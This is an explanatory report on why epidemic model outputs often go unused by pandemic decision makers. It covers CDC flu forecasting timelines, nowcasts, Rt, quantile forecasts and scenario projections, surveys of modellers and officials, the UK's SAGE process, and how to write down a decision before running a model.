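# Why epidemic model outputs often fail to reach pandemic decision makers, and what a tool to translate them needs

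## What epidemic models produce and who is meant to use it

An epidemic model is a simplified mathematical description of an outbreak. Health agencies use models to estimate how many people a disease has infected, whether that number is growing, and how many patients hospitals should expect over the next few weeks. Transmission models represent how a disease spreads as infectious people meet susceptible ones, some of whom fall ill and later recover or die. Statistical surveillance models leave out most of that mechanism. Modellers fit them to reported health data, such as weekly hospital admissions, to estimate current disease activity or predict it in the near future. Many teams combine the two approaches.

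Governments wanted this kind of work well before COVID-19. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting challenge nearly every year since the winter of 2013–14, according to its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). *CDC Grand Rounds* (Fischer, Santibanez and colleagues, 2016) describes a model from the West African Ebola epidemic that predicted which districts the virus would reach next, so officials could choose where to strengthen surveillance first.

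### From a patient's test to a published forecast

Seasonal flu in the United States is a convenient example of how a forecast is made, because CDC keeps a fixed weekly timetable and publishes most of it. Suppose a woman arrives at a US hospital with influenza on Sunday 22 November 2026.

1. Infection. She caught the virus some days earlier, and nobody recorded the moment. CDC's *Rt*, a chapter of the agency's modelling handbook, puts the whole lag between an infection and a recorded visit, admission or death at days to weeks.
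2. Test. The hospital confirms influenza and counts her as a new admission. This adds hours if the laboratory is quick. If the result comes back after the day of admission, the hospital need not go back and add her, under the rules in CDC's *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Reporting* (2024), so some patients never enter the count at all.
3. End of the week. Hospitals report in weeks that run from Sunday to Saturday. Her admission waits six days for the week to close on 28 November.
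4. Hospital report. The hospital has until 11:59 pm Pacific time on Tuesday 1 December to send its totals, which adds up to three days.
5. Release. CDC releases the figures on Wednesday 2 December. They are still preliminary: Delphi's *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, the documentation of a public archive of health data, gives a lag of about four days for the preliminary figures and six or seven for the finalized ones.
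6. Modelling. Teams at universities, companies and agencies run their models and submit by 11 pm Eastern time the same Wednesday, if the timetable in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, the instructions for last season's forecasters, still holds. This step takes only hours.
7. Publication. CDC merges the submissions into one combined forecast, called an ensemble, and had it on its website by Friday 4 December, two days later.

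By then, twelve days have passed since the woman was admitted, and more since she was infected. The same process can take far longer where a sample has to travel by road to a distant laboratory.

That Friday, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) predicted that US hospitals would likely report between 14,200 and 53,300 new flu admissions in the week ending 19 December. The ensemble drew on 53 forecasts from 43 groups. CDC also warned that fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week, both nationally and in 33 states, which could make the forecast less reliable.

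Forecasts can also stop entirely when the data behind them is unavailable. A federal shutdown in October and November 2025 paused the release of emergency department data, and the Flu MetroCast Hub, which collects forecasts for individual cities, planned to open its season with only New York City if the shutdown continued.

### What comes out, and how far to trust it

CDC's *How Does CFA Support Outbreak Response Efforts*, a one-page guide from the agency's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA), lists four questions decision makers ask: what is happening now, how worried to be, what is coming next, and how to respond. Early in an outbreak, when data are scarce, a written risk assessment based on expert judgement usually answers the question of how worried to be. The other three questions need different kinds of model output, which are easy to confuse with one another.

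Even simple hospital counts can be confused. New admissions are the patients admitted during a week, while occupancy is the number of patients in hospital beds on a given day. US hospitals report both, with occupancy recorded each Wednesday. According to CDC's protocol, hospitals that enter occupancy as new admissions inflate the admission rate for their whole county. CDC's flu forecast covers admissions, so a manager who wants to know whether beds will run out must also account for how long patients stay.

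A nowcast estimates the present situation, allowing for cases that have occurred but have not yet been reported. If 60 admissions have been reported for a given day, and reports at this stage usually cover about three quarters of the final total, the nowcast is about 80. CDC's *Modeling across different time horizons* explains that without this adjustment, the last few days of a chart tend to slope downwards even while an epidemic is growing.

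The reproduction number, written Rt, is the average number of new infections that each currently infectious person causes. Above 1 the epidemic grows, below 1 it shrinks. In outline the calculation is a ratio:

$$R_t = \frac{I_t}{w_1 I_{t-1} + w_2 I_{t-2} + w_3 I_{t-3} + \dots}$$

Here I is the number of new infections on a day, and the weights w reflect how infectious people are one day, two days and so on after catching the disease. If there are 120 new infections today and the weighted sum of earlier infections is 100, Rt is 1.2. Surveillance finds only a share of true infections (the ascertainment rate), but if that share stays constant, it cancels out of the ratio. If it changes quickly, for example because of a test shortage, Rt will be wrong for a while.

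Rt doesn't measure how many people are infected. A village with ten infections and an Rt of 1.5 has a smaller immediate problem than a city with ten thousand infections and an Rt of 0.9. CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2026), which maps categories based on the probability that Rt exceeds 1, recommends using Rt alongside measures of how much disease there is. Rt also doesn't explain why a trend has changed direction. It is attractive because it shows such changes quickly. In October 2026, CDC launched a more local version of its trends site. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reported the agency's statement that the method identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches at state level, and up to a week and a half earlier at community level.

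A forecast gives probabilities for what will happen, usually over the next one to four weeks. Forecasters write those probabilities as quantiles, each of which pairs a number with the chance that the outcome will be at or below it. For example, one row in CDC's public archive, from a model built at Indiana University, pairs 3 flu admissions in Massachusetts for the week ending 28 October 2023 with 0.025. This means the model gave about a one in forty chance that the state would have three or fewer admissions that week. A full forecast contains several such rows. Here is an invented forecast for a single county.

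| Quantile level | New flu admissions, week ending 19 December |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 100 |
| 0.975 | 160 |

In plain words, the forecast is that the county is as likely to see more than 80 flu admissions that week as fewer. There is an even chance of between 65 and 100 admissions, which is the 50% prediction interval, and one chance in four of more than 100. The 95% interval runs from 40 to 160, with one chance in 40 of more than 160. CDC's headline range of 14,200 to 53,300 is described as "likely", with no percentage, so someone who reads only the summary cannot tell how often to expect a result outside it.

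Quantiles for separate weeks also don't show whether bad weeks are likely to come in a row, which matters because two consecutive bad weeks can fill a ward when one would not. CDC therefore also lets teams submit 100 sample trajectories, each a possible path through all the weeks.

Forecasts do worst when the trend changes direction. In the 2025–26 season, the CDC ensemble ranked seventh of 39 models and consistently beat a baseline that repeats last week's number. Yet its 50% and 95% intervals both missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January, when hospitals most want warning. People can also make an epidemic forecast wrong by acting on it, a problem weather forecasters do not face.

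A scenario projection calculates what would happen in the months ahead if stated assumptions held, such as a given vaccination rate. It is not a prediction. Suppose a team projects 1,000 hospital admissions if half the population is vaccinated, but only 30% are, and 1,400 patients arrive. The gap of 400 does not show that the model was bad, because uptake was lower than the scenario assumed. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) divides such a gap into error from the world departing from the scenario and error from the model's own miscalibration. It argues that miscalibration matters most, since people make decisions on the scenarios as modelled. However, miscalibration is hard to measure because nobody observes how many patients would have come at 50% uptake.

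### Who decides what

Hospital managers decide about rosters, wards and planned operations. Local and state health departments decide where to send tests and staff, when to warn the public and how to investigate clusters. Governments generally decide on national restrictions and vaccination campaigns. In most countries, the health ministry had the main role in such decisions during COVID-19, according to *Advanced Analytics to Inform Decision Making During Public Health Emergencies* (Christen, van Elsland and colleagues, 2024). The report records a 2023 workshop in Berlin of 28 modellers and public health decision makers from 16 countries.

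The bodies above the ministries mostly advise. The World Health Organization (WHO) issues guidance and can declare an international emergency. Africa CDC does similar work for the African Union, and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) assesses risks for the European Union, but neither can order a government to close schools. The US CDC advises and funds state health departments, which hold most of the legal powers. Aid groups such as Médecins Sans Frontières, by contrast, run treatment centres and decide where to open new ones.

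All these people need to know the decision lead time, which is the time between choosing an action and the action taking effect. The lead times below are rough illustrations and vary a great deal from place to place. Only the last has a source. Lauren Ancel Meyers, who leads a flu forecasting centre at the University of Texas at Austin, said in *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC* (Yarbrough, 2026) that an effective vaccine could take months to become widely available in a new flu pandemic.

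| Decision | Who usually makes it | Rough lead time | Output that looks far enough ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move nurses between wards | Hospital manager | Hours to a day | Nowcast |
| Postpone planned operations to free beds | Hospital manager | Several days | Forecast |
| Hire temporary staff and open a ward | Hospital manager | One to three weeks | Forecast, barely |
| Buy and distribute more tests | Health department | Two to six weeks | Forecast or scenario projection |
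| Build and staff a treatment centre | Ministry or aid group | Several weeks | Scenario projection |
| Vaccinate against a new flu strain | Ministry | Months | Scenario projection |

The flu forecast that CDC posted on 4 December covered the next fifteen days, to 19 December. However accurate it is, it can't help anyone whose action needs three weeks to take effect.

### The networks between modellers and users

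A preparedness network is the set of linked agencies, hospitals, aid groups and modelling teams that plan for and respond to outbreaks. The United States has several overlapping networks. FluSight, the weekly flu exercise described above, is running this winter. Insight Net, which CFA set up in 2023, connects modellers with state and local health departments. As of August 2026 it had 13 funded centres and 180 other partners, and CDC's *Insight Net* reports more than $148 million in awards to date. When measles broke out in Texas in 2025, an Insight Net centre worked with Austin's health department to build a simulator that showed schools how vaccination would affect an outbreak. Centres in Utah and South Carolina then adapted it to their own questions.

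The newest is CDC's Network of Influenza Modeling and Forecasting Centers, which has six centres. Yarbrough reports that the one Meyers leads has a five-year agreement to improve seasonal forecasts and rehearse responses to a flu pandemic. CFA's place in the budget is less settled. The fiscal year 2027 request would move its work into CDC's data modernization programme, but with more money for the combined effort, according to NACCHO, the association of US county and city health officials.

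International links are looser. WHO convened an informal network of modellers in mid-January 2020, and participants in the Berlin workshop valued it because it gave them early information and credibility in their own countries. They also saw a need for a lasting global network with regional hubs.

### The translation layer

Christen and colleagues divide the people involved into those who produce evidence, those who consume it, and "evidence translators" who work between them. The translators include individual advisers, committees, consulting firms, aid groups, and WHO. They are needed because, as Fischer and colleagues write, models can frame choices but "will seldom tell decision-makers which specific choices to make."

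The translation layer is the tools, people and procedures that turn a model's output into a measure tied to a particular decision. It may be a large software system, or one epidemiologist with a spreadsheet and the hospital's phone number. Its tasks, in order, are these:

1. Define the decision: who will act, what they can do, and by what date they must choose.
2. Correct the data for late reports and missed cases.
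3. Add staffed capacity, meaning the number of patients who can be treated with the beds, workers and supplies available now.
4. Turn the forecast into a risk measure, such as the probability that patients will outnumber staffed beds, and agree on the level at which to act.
5. Present the result, with an intermediary at hand who understands both the modelling and the decision.
6. Check afterwards whether the decisions came out better than they would have without it.

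Suppose the invented county's hospitals can staff beds for 100 new flu patients in the week that begins on Sunday 13 December, and temporary nurses need eight days' notice. For simplicity, this ignores how long each patient stays. The five rows of quantiles then reduce to a message that a manager can use on Friday 4 December: "There is a one in four chance that we will have more new flu patients than we can staff beds for in the week of the 13th. If we want extra nurses by then, we have to book them by tomorrow."

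## What studies of users found about why outputs go unused

There is no good estimate of how often epidemic models change a decision. For *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, Rao, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) looked for one. They screened about 4,000 articles published since January 2019 and kept 33 with reflections on how modelling had informed an outbreak response. None assessed usefulness objectively. In 31, modellers described their own work, and only two gave the views of decision makers.

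The review is therefore more useful for learning what frustrates modellers than for learning why a minister set a report aside. Even its list of frustrations may be incomplete. Rao and colleagues warn that authors may prefer not to write about failed attempts, especially when the problems were political or personal. Most of the reviewed articles also concerned COVID-19 and came from high-income countries.

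The term "unused" is also ambiguous. A forecast may never reach the decision maker, or the decision maker may receive it but give other considerations more weight, or use it without saying so. Poulin and Taylor (2024), in *Supporting Health Department Decision Makers with Disease Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics*, surveyed US state and territorial health agencies, and one respondent wrote that staff often discuss models among themselves but rarely cite them in public to defend a decision. Most studies don't separate these cases, although only the first is plainly a failure of translation.

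### Who the researchers asked

*Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey with the widest reach. Its lead author also wrote up the Berlin workshop. Between September 2024 and March 2025, the survey enrolled 143 people from 46 countries, 105 of whom said they had taken part in policy discussions about COVID-19. The team also interviewed 13 people and analysed 11 of the interviews. Survey respondents chose from a list of barriers to using forecasts, and the most common choices differed with national income.

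| Country income group | Barriers chosen most often |
|---|---|
| High (33 people) | Forecasts not relevant to the context (30%); colleagues did not understand the forecasts (18%) |
| Upper-middle (14 people) | Forecasts came too late (36%); needed outcome measures missing, inappropriate assumptions, too many limitations (29% each) |
| Lower-middle (50 people) | Too many limitations (28%); respondent did not understand the methodology (26%) |
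| Low (19 people) | Colleagues did not understand the methodology, or the forecasts (32% each) |

In the abstract, Christen and colleagues give a much starker contrast than their results support. They write that 47% of respondents in low- and lower-middle-income countries reported that colleagues did not understand the modelling methodology, compared with 3% in high-income countries. In the body of the paper and its summary table, the figures for colleagues are 32% in low-income, 22% in lower-middle-income and 15% in high-income countries. The 3% is the share of high-income respondents who said they themselves did not understand the methodology.

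The 47% looks like a mistaken sum of percentages from separate groups. In the two poorer groups, 21% and 26% of respondents said that they themselves did not understand the methodology. When those groups are pooled, about 25% of respondents reported the problem in colleagues, compared with 15% in high-income countries, a modest gap between small samples. The gap in respondents' own understanding is wider, at about 25% compared with 3%, and the difference between richer and poorer countries on that question was statistically significant.

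The sample has other weaknesses. The team recruited largely through professional networks and a modelling conference, few politicians took part, and people who never looked at a forecast are unlikely to fill in a survey about forecasts. The team also asked participants to recall events from several years earlier.

Most other studies also drew on more researchers than decision makers. For *The future of pandemic modeling in support of decision making*, Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 85 people in 14 countries, starting with their own contacts. Just over half worked at academic or research institutions, and only 15 were decision makers. For *Lessons learned from COVID-19 modelling efforts for policy decision-making*, which concentrated on low- and middle-income countries, Owek, Guleid and colleagues (2024) collected 69 survey responses, interviewed 25 people and held workshops with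 110 participants. Researchers outnumbered policymakers by at least two to one in all three groups. *Understanding evidence ecosystems* (Sié, Fofana and colleagues, 2024), a study of Burkina Faso, India, Kenya and Nigeria, had a better balance. It drew on 147 survey responses and interviews with 83 people, 33 of whom were decision makers.

Three American studies look more closely at users. For *Use of Modeling to Inform Decision Making in North Carolina*, Johnson, Biddell and colleagues (2022) interviewed 44 local decision makers during the first year of the pandemic, including a sheriff, a school superintendent and a Presbyterian minister. Only 19 had anything substantial to say about models. The interviewer didn't press everyone on the subject, and dropped it when someone still hadn't heard of models after an explanation and an example. Some of the other 25 may therefore not have used models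 simply because they didn't know any existed.

*Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling* (2025) draws on 16 interviews with 23 people from nine state and local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. Participants needed some experience with models to qualify, so the study can't explain why other departments never start using them.

Of these studies, only Poulin and Taylor's survey counted agencies that didn't use forecasts. In spring 2023, 19 of 28 agencies said they used disease forecasts to inform communications and decisions, and nine said they did not. Seven of the 28 had never heard of CFA's materials, and eight more knew of them but didn't use them.

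### What gets in the way

Bad data is the most common complaint. It was the most common topic in Moran and colleagues' interviews, raised by 35% of people, and 13 of the 33 articles in the review reported it. A policymaker in Madagascar told Christen and colleagues that "if the data had arrived on time, there wouldn't have been forecasting problems." In Nigeria, a decision maker complained to Sié and colleagues that the country doesn't know how many people are born or die, and asked, "where will the modeling data come from?" Rich countries have milder versions of these problems. Some rural US health departments still receive case reports by fax. Privacy rules can also stop small departments from sharing counts below 11, which may be most of the counts in a small county.

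Outputs can also arrive late when the data is fine. A modeller in India described a health technology assessment that took more than a year, by which time the ministry division that needed it had already decided. That wasn't an outbreak study, and the time pressure is worse in an outbreak. Researchers told Owek and colleagues that policymakers expected results faster than teams could run the models and write them up, even working around the clock.

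Sometimes modellers produce outputs that don't address the questions decision makers have. One modeller told Moran and colleagues that the team ended up "guessing what interventions might be considered", because policymakers hadn't said what they were willing to do. Health departments in the western US pointed out that a scenario about masks is no use in a place that doesn't allow mask rules. In the international survey, respondents from high-income countries chose irrelevance to the local context as a barrier more often than lateness or any problem with understanding. Those countries have the most modellers, so more modelling alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

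A related complaint is that models address the right decision but leave out the quantity needed to make it. One state official told Poulin and Taylor that leaders often prioritise questions about healthcare resources over the epidemiological ones that come naturally to modellers, and that useful models need to cover both. In North Carolina, people asked for information on spread within particular groups and on how remote schooling affected children's development. Few respondents reported this problem; the 29% of upper-middle-income respondents who said the measures they needed were missing amounts to four people. Still, modellers can easily overlook it, because a forecast can predict infections very well without covering the supply of nurses.

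Outputs also go unused because they are hard to understand. Of the ten written answers that Poulin and Taylor received about why agencies don't use forecasts, six mention a shortage of staff, skills or expertise, and only one mentions insufficient data. One respondent wrote that health officials hadn't been taught enough about interpreting forecasts to feel confident using them. Using several models at once can add to the confusion. Rao and colleagues describe teams with different assumptions giving decision makers conflicting results, which led to confusion and then to loss of interest.

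Not everyone needs to understand the method, though. Some of the people interviewed in North Carolina lacked the training to judge models themselves, so they used only those that their local health director had approved.

Local fit matters more than I would have guessed from the modelling literature.

A county health director in North Carolina told Johnson and colleagues that the available models were at best state-level, while the county's numbers were moving differently from the state's. In the international survey, between 20% and 26% of respondents in each group outside the high-income countries named the lack of locally developed models or capacity as a barrier. Interviews showed, as the survey had not, that some people actively resisted models from abroad because outsiders had imposed them without consultation.

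A local model is not always possible, however. Predictions for a single small county are too erratic to trust, and pooling several counties to get enough cases produces a result that no longer describes any one of them. Models can sometimes still be useful in small places. Iceland's daily numbers fluctuated "like a sawtooth", as an official there put it, but projections from a university team helped justify a rapid expansion of intensive care.

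The Icelandic officials also knew whom to ask. In Owek and colleagues' interviews, people who had worked together before the pandemic described easier exchanges during it, and one workshop participant said that trust can't be built overnight in an emergency. When Christen and colleagues asked what gave people confidence in a forecast, knowing the modellers' earlier work ranked first or joint first in three of the four income groups, and direct interaction with modellers ranked first in the other. This evidence is biased, because researchers who recruit through their contacts will mostly reach people who already have ties to researchers.

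In Owek and colleagues' survey, both researchers and policymakers ranked intermediaries as the least preferred way to pass on results and favoured face-to-face briefings. But Sié and colleagues found that in Burkina Faso, modellers outside government reached it almost entirely through intermediary organisations. They suggest that as a country's capacity grows, people inside the modelling groups tend to take over this work from separate organisations. The evidence is tentative because it comes from only four countries, but this shift would explain why people who can contact modellers directly don't want an intermediary.

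Politics is the hardest cause to measure. A researcher in Latin America told Owek and colleagues that the government had completely ignored scientists' advice. Some modellers in Asia went to the press because they couldn't reach policymakers, and modelling groups also competed with one another. Rao and colleagues found no such rivalry in the published articles, as one would expect if authors leave it out. Politics was less overt in North Carolina, where most interviewees were wary of a decision that would draw bad publicity if their local model proved wrong.

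| Cause | Surveys | Interviews | Modellers' published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or poor data | Yes | Yes, in nearly every study | Yes, the most common barrier |
| Wrong question | Yes, mainly in high-income countries | Yes | Little |
| Missing outcome measures | A few respondents | A few people | Little |
| Outputs not understood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No local model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No trusted contact | Indirectly, as a source of confidence | Yes | Yes |
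| Politics | Isolated comments | Yes | Mostly as fragmented decision-making |

Data problems, poor understanding and the lack of a local model have the broadest support as reasons outputs go unused. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies overlap. One of the two articles with decision makers' views in the review by Rao and colleagues is the North Carolina study, and they took some of their other articles from the review by Owek and colleagues. The ranking also depends on who answers. Modellers complain about data, which they work with every day, while agencies that don't use forecasts complain about having nobody to interpret them.

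### Were decision makers right to set the models aside?

Some people in these studies doubt that the outputs deserved more use than they got, an assumption behind all seven causes. A data specialist at a state health department said policymakers "shouldn't trust [forecasts] that much" because COVID-19 forecasting still wasn't very good. In four of the ten written answers from US agencies, the reasons for not using forecasts include inaccuracy or inconsistency. Moran and colleagues accept that models frequently failed at critical moments, such as when a new variant emerged, and CDC's flu ensemble had the same weakness last winter. If this explanation is right, the outputs reached the right people, who looked at them and had good reason to give them little weight.

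This is probably right about some forecasts, but some decisions need less accuracy than others. A policymaker told Christen and colleagues that the issue was usually binary, such as whether to order more tests, and didn't require a precise estimate. If every plausible forecast shows a hospital running out of beds, it matters little that they disagree about the date of the peak. Emergency managers in North Carolina used models in this way, to see how bad things might get and whether they had the resources to cope. Uncertainty makes a forecast a poor reason to act only when the plausible outcomes would justify different choices, and none of these studies checked how often that was so.

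It is also possible that the models were sound and decision makers rejected a recommendation for other reasons. Closing schools means weighing fewer infections against lost education, and two people who agree on every number may still disagree about whether to do it. Decision makers, not modellers, are accountable for that judgement. A rejected recommendation may therefore not be an unused output, since a minister can read a projection carefully, believe it, and still choose a different policy.

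I find no good way to separate this from the other causes using surveys.

A respondent who says that a forecast was "not relevant" may mean that it covered the wrong district, or that the decision rested on money. Even when a choice looks purely political, it may be partly due to the model leaving out an outcome that mattered to the decision. Someone weighing hospital admissions against lost schooling needs an estimate of both, and if the model covers only admissions, they must guess how much schooling would be lost.

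The most practical objection is that simple statistics were more useful. In the three western states, dashboards showing basic incidence rates became the main tool of both state and local departments during the pandemic. Local decision makers in North Carolina who lacked a suitable model followed the daily figures instead. One agency told Poulin and Taylor that other surveillance data was useful and easier to get than a forecast. Some modellers sympathise. One told Moran and colleagues that nobody should forecast before they can say how much disease there is today.

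A count of current patients may well be enough for a decision that takes effect the same day. It is less useful to someone who must book nurses eight days ahead, and late reports distort the most recent counts. Departments used dashboards partly because they lacked the staff for anything more complex, so the popularity of dashboards does not show that they led to better decisions. Testing this would require comparing decisions made with a dashboard against decisions made with a forecast, and the review found no assessment of that kind.

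### How modelling reached ministers in the United Kingdom

The UK is a useful test because several of the usual obstacles were absent. It had plenty of modellers working on British data and an established route to government. McCabe and Donnelly (2021) describe that route in *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*. Modelling groups took their results to a committee called SPI-M, which compared and combined them. SPI-M reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which considered the modelling along with other evidence and wrote a consensus statement for the ministers who made the decisions.

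McCabe and Donnelly also surveyed people who had sat on these committees or similar ones, and interviewed 11 advisers and communication experts. Of the 174 people they emailed, 46 replied. 15% of respondents called their involvement in policy decisions highly influential, while 41% called it minimal. Several thought this was appropriate, since their job was to supply evidence.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, examined decisions by the UK's four governments from the emergence of the virus in January 2020 until the last restrictions ended in 2022. Hallett (2025), in *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*, concluded that the response was repeatedly "too little, too late". According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the report cites a retrospective scenario projection that England's first wave would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths if a mandatory lockdown had begun on or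 immediately after 16 March 2020, rather than on 23 March.

Before the first lockdown, SAGE saw results from two modelling studies with different assumptions and exact estimates. Although the numbers were very uncertain, both studies concluded that without sufficient measures the epidemic would overwhelm critical care. Their agreement is evidence against the idea that ministers hesitated because the models were too uncertain. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because 79% of the advisers surveyed said that different models generally rested on similar assumptions, and models that share an assumption can share a mistake. Uncertainty explains more about the preceding weeks, as Hallett acknowledged that decision makers initially had neither the data nor a full understanding of the epidemic.

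Simple statistics wouldn't have helped at that stage, because the case counts came from the same limited data. They became more useful later. The BBC's head of statistics described moving from reporting individual modelling studies to reporting measures such as case numbers, and a former chief scientific adviser valued the national infection surveys as an independent check on the models. But case counts can't show how closing schools would affect next month's hospital admissions, which is the kind of question ministers had to consider.

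Delivery failures such as late data, the lack of a local model or the lack of a contact don't explain much about the decision in September 2020. SAGE's minutes of 21 September listed five measures to consider for reversing an exponential rise in cases, including a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown meant to interrupt the spread. Ministers did not adopt the package at that time, although the advice dealt with actions open to the government and came from a body that had been advising them for months.

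A difference in values might explain why ministers refused a circuit-breaker. They had to weigh the harm from another lockdown against the infections it would prevent, and Hallett said that there was often no right answer or good outcome. But the Inquiry also found that advice had lacked proper economic and social modelling, according to the prime minister's summary to Parliament (Starmer, 2025). So ministers had numbers for infections and hospital demand, but much less for jobs, schooling or isolation. The refusal alone can't show whether they made a considered judgement about those harms or guessed.

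Modellers also lacked information they needed from the government. Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M's operational group, told the Inquiry that the government had not shared its policies for managing the pandemic or said what it would count as a successful outcome. He said this kept the group from helping as much as it could have, because "we cannot make a policy-neutral model" (quoted in openDemocracy).

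This is consistent with McCabe and Donnelly's survey, even though 85% of respondents said that discussions with decision makers at least sometimes shaped the scenarios they modelled. Many added that those discussions went through SPI-M's secretariat, and that more information flowed to government than back. Modellers could therefore receive a request to model the reopening of schools without learning why the government wanted to know. If they had been told how many hospital admissions ministers would accept to keep schools open, they could have searched for the mildest restrictions that kept admissions below that number, but according to Medley, nobody told them.

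## Defining the decision before running the model

British modellers began to learn what ministers wanted in January 2021, when the Cabinet Office started sending people to meetings of SPI-M's operational group. The modellers gathered that success meant avoiding a major surge in infections over the next six months, openDemocracy reported from the Inquiry. With that goal, they could give the practical advice to lift restrictions slowly and in order, so that the effect of each step could be seen in the data before the next one was taken.

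For most of 2020 they had lacked even that, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* lists this among the constraints on SAGE's advice. SAGE did not model a lockdown early in 2020 because its participants believed ministers would find one unpalatable, according to the Inquiry's full report. The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* (2020) describes how COBR, the government's emergency committee, sometimes sent SAGE questions so poorly formulated that advisers struggled to give useful answers.

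### Writing the decision down

A decision specification records who has to decide, what their options are, and what they need to know before deciding. The decision maker and the modellers fill it in together before anyone runs a model. Here is an example for an invented county that may need more rapid tests this winter.

| Item | Entry for the test order |
|---|---|
| Decision maker | The county health director |
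| Options | Order 10,000 more tests, or order none |
| Date to choose by | Monday 14 December; the supplier's next order date is 28 December |
| Lead time | Three weeks from order to clinic |
| Outcome that matters | People with symptoms who come to a clinic and can't get a test |
| Result that would change the choice | A chance above one in three that the 20,000 tests in stock will run out before the next order could arrive |

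Tests ordered on 14 December reach clinics on 4 January, and tests ordered on 28 December arrive on 18 January. If the director orders nothing on 14 December, the current stock must last until 18 January. The modellers therefore need to estimate the probability that clinics will need more than 20,000 tests between 14 December and 17 January.

A standard flu forecast doesn't give this number. The target counts all tests, including those for people who turn out to have a cold, and it is a total for five weeks, which is further ahead than most forecasts go. The director could make the modellers' job easier by asking the supplier to take orders every week. If the supplier agreed, the stock would only have to last until 11 January, and a four-week forecast would be enough.

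What the modellers should estimate depends on which outcome matters most to the director. If it is outbreaks in care homes, they should estimate how many tests the homes will need. Setting aside part of the existing stock may then solve the problem without ordering more. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, a study of the UK's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in livestock, warns that different objectives can significantly change which control measure looks best. It recommends settling the objective first, ideally with everyone affected.

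The list of options needs as much care, because an assumption can remove an option without anyone noticing. In early March 2020, British planners assumed that 13 weeks was a realistic maximum for any intervention. *Science and policy in extremis* (2020) argues that this limit, combined with optimism about the virus's spread and surveillance, made it seem best to delay measures that England urgently needed. Between 2 and 23 March, cumulative infections there rose from about 13,500 to about 1.6 million.

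The last item is often the hardest to fill in. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, cite evidence from psychology that decision makers often need help putting their concerns into words, and recommend a back-and-forth conversation. One way to start is to ask what the director would do at two extremes, such as clinics needing 10,000 tests or 40,000. If the answer is the same for both, the county doesn't need a model for this decision.

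### Forecast or causal scenario

A director ordering tests can use a forecast of how many people will fall ill in the next five weeks, because the order will barely change that number. A hospital manager who wants to know how many patients to expect in two weeks can also use a forecast. A minister considering school closures needs a causal scenario, because the closures are meant to change the epidemic. A causal scenario is a scenario projection from a model that represents how the closures would affect contacts and infections.

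The same event can call for both scenario projections and a forecast. Runge and colleagues distinguish interventions, which a decision maker controls, from uncertainties, which they don't, and note that one person's intervention may be another's uncertainty. School closure, for example, is an uncertainty for a hospital manager. If modellers project an average of 800 admissions with schools closed and 1,000 with schools open, and the manager thinks there is a 30% chance of closure, weighting the two projections by their probabilities gives an average forecast of 940 admissions.

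A model that forecasts well may still be wrong about what would happen if officials made a different decision. Suppose a region has had ten flu waves. In the five severe ones, officials closed schools and each wave brought 800 admissions, although there would have been 1,000 without the closure. In the five mild waves, schools stayed open and each wave brought 400 admissions. A statistical model fitted to these records associates closed schools with 800 admissions and open schools with 400, so closing schools appears to double admissions when it actually cuts them by a fifth. The model will forecast well as long as officials keep closing schools only in severe waves. But a minister who uses it during a severe wave to see what would happen with schools open will get 400 admissions, when the right answer is 1,000.

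More records of the same kind would not fix this. Adding the severity of each wave would help, but officials also react to things no dataset contains, such as a worried phone call from a hospital. *Improving Decision Support for Infectious Disease Prevention and Control* (Manheim, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the research organisation RAND, recommends statistical models for questions such as when an outbreak will peak. For comparing interventions, it favours models built on a theory of how the disease spreads, even though these are less useful for forecasting.

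Policies can also change the data. If schools run a testing programme, closing them will reduce reported cases whether or not infections fall. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why a model that forecasts well may not be useful for policy, and proposes models that separate the true state of the epidemic from what surveillance picks up.

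Their own experiment shows how difficult this is. They trained a language model on US COVID-19 data to predict whether hospitalisations would rise or fall, then used it to simulate policies proposed by other AI models. Under GPT-4o-mini's policies, simulated hospitalisations fell by 46.5% over six weeks, compared with an actual fall of 37.1%. But the simulator was trained on data from states that chose their policies in response to their outbreaks, so it may have the same fault as the model in the school example. The larger fall is therefore weak evidence that the proposed policies would have worked better.

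A causal scenario has a different weakness, because someone has to supply the effect of the intervention. If the modellers assume that closing schools halves contacts between children, but it only cuts them by a quarter, the projection will be too hopeful. Critics can at least see that assumption and dispute it. *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks* argues that people ultimately judge decision makers on the intervention they choose, not on how accurate the forecast was.

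### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose a county with staffed beds for 100 flu patients publishes a forecast of 140. Alarmed residents stay at home, and only 95 patients arrive. The forecast was 45 too high because residents acted on it, which kept admissions within capacity. *Performative paternalism* describes the same problem with COVID-19 models, whose predictions prompted measures and behaviour that the models had not included.

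Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated this feedback. In their basic transmission model, people reduced their contacts in response to either the current number of infections or a forecast of the peak. Responding quickly to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, while responding to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. Overestimating the peak lowered it further, while underestimating it led people to relax, which raised it.

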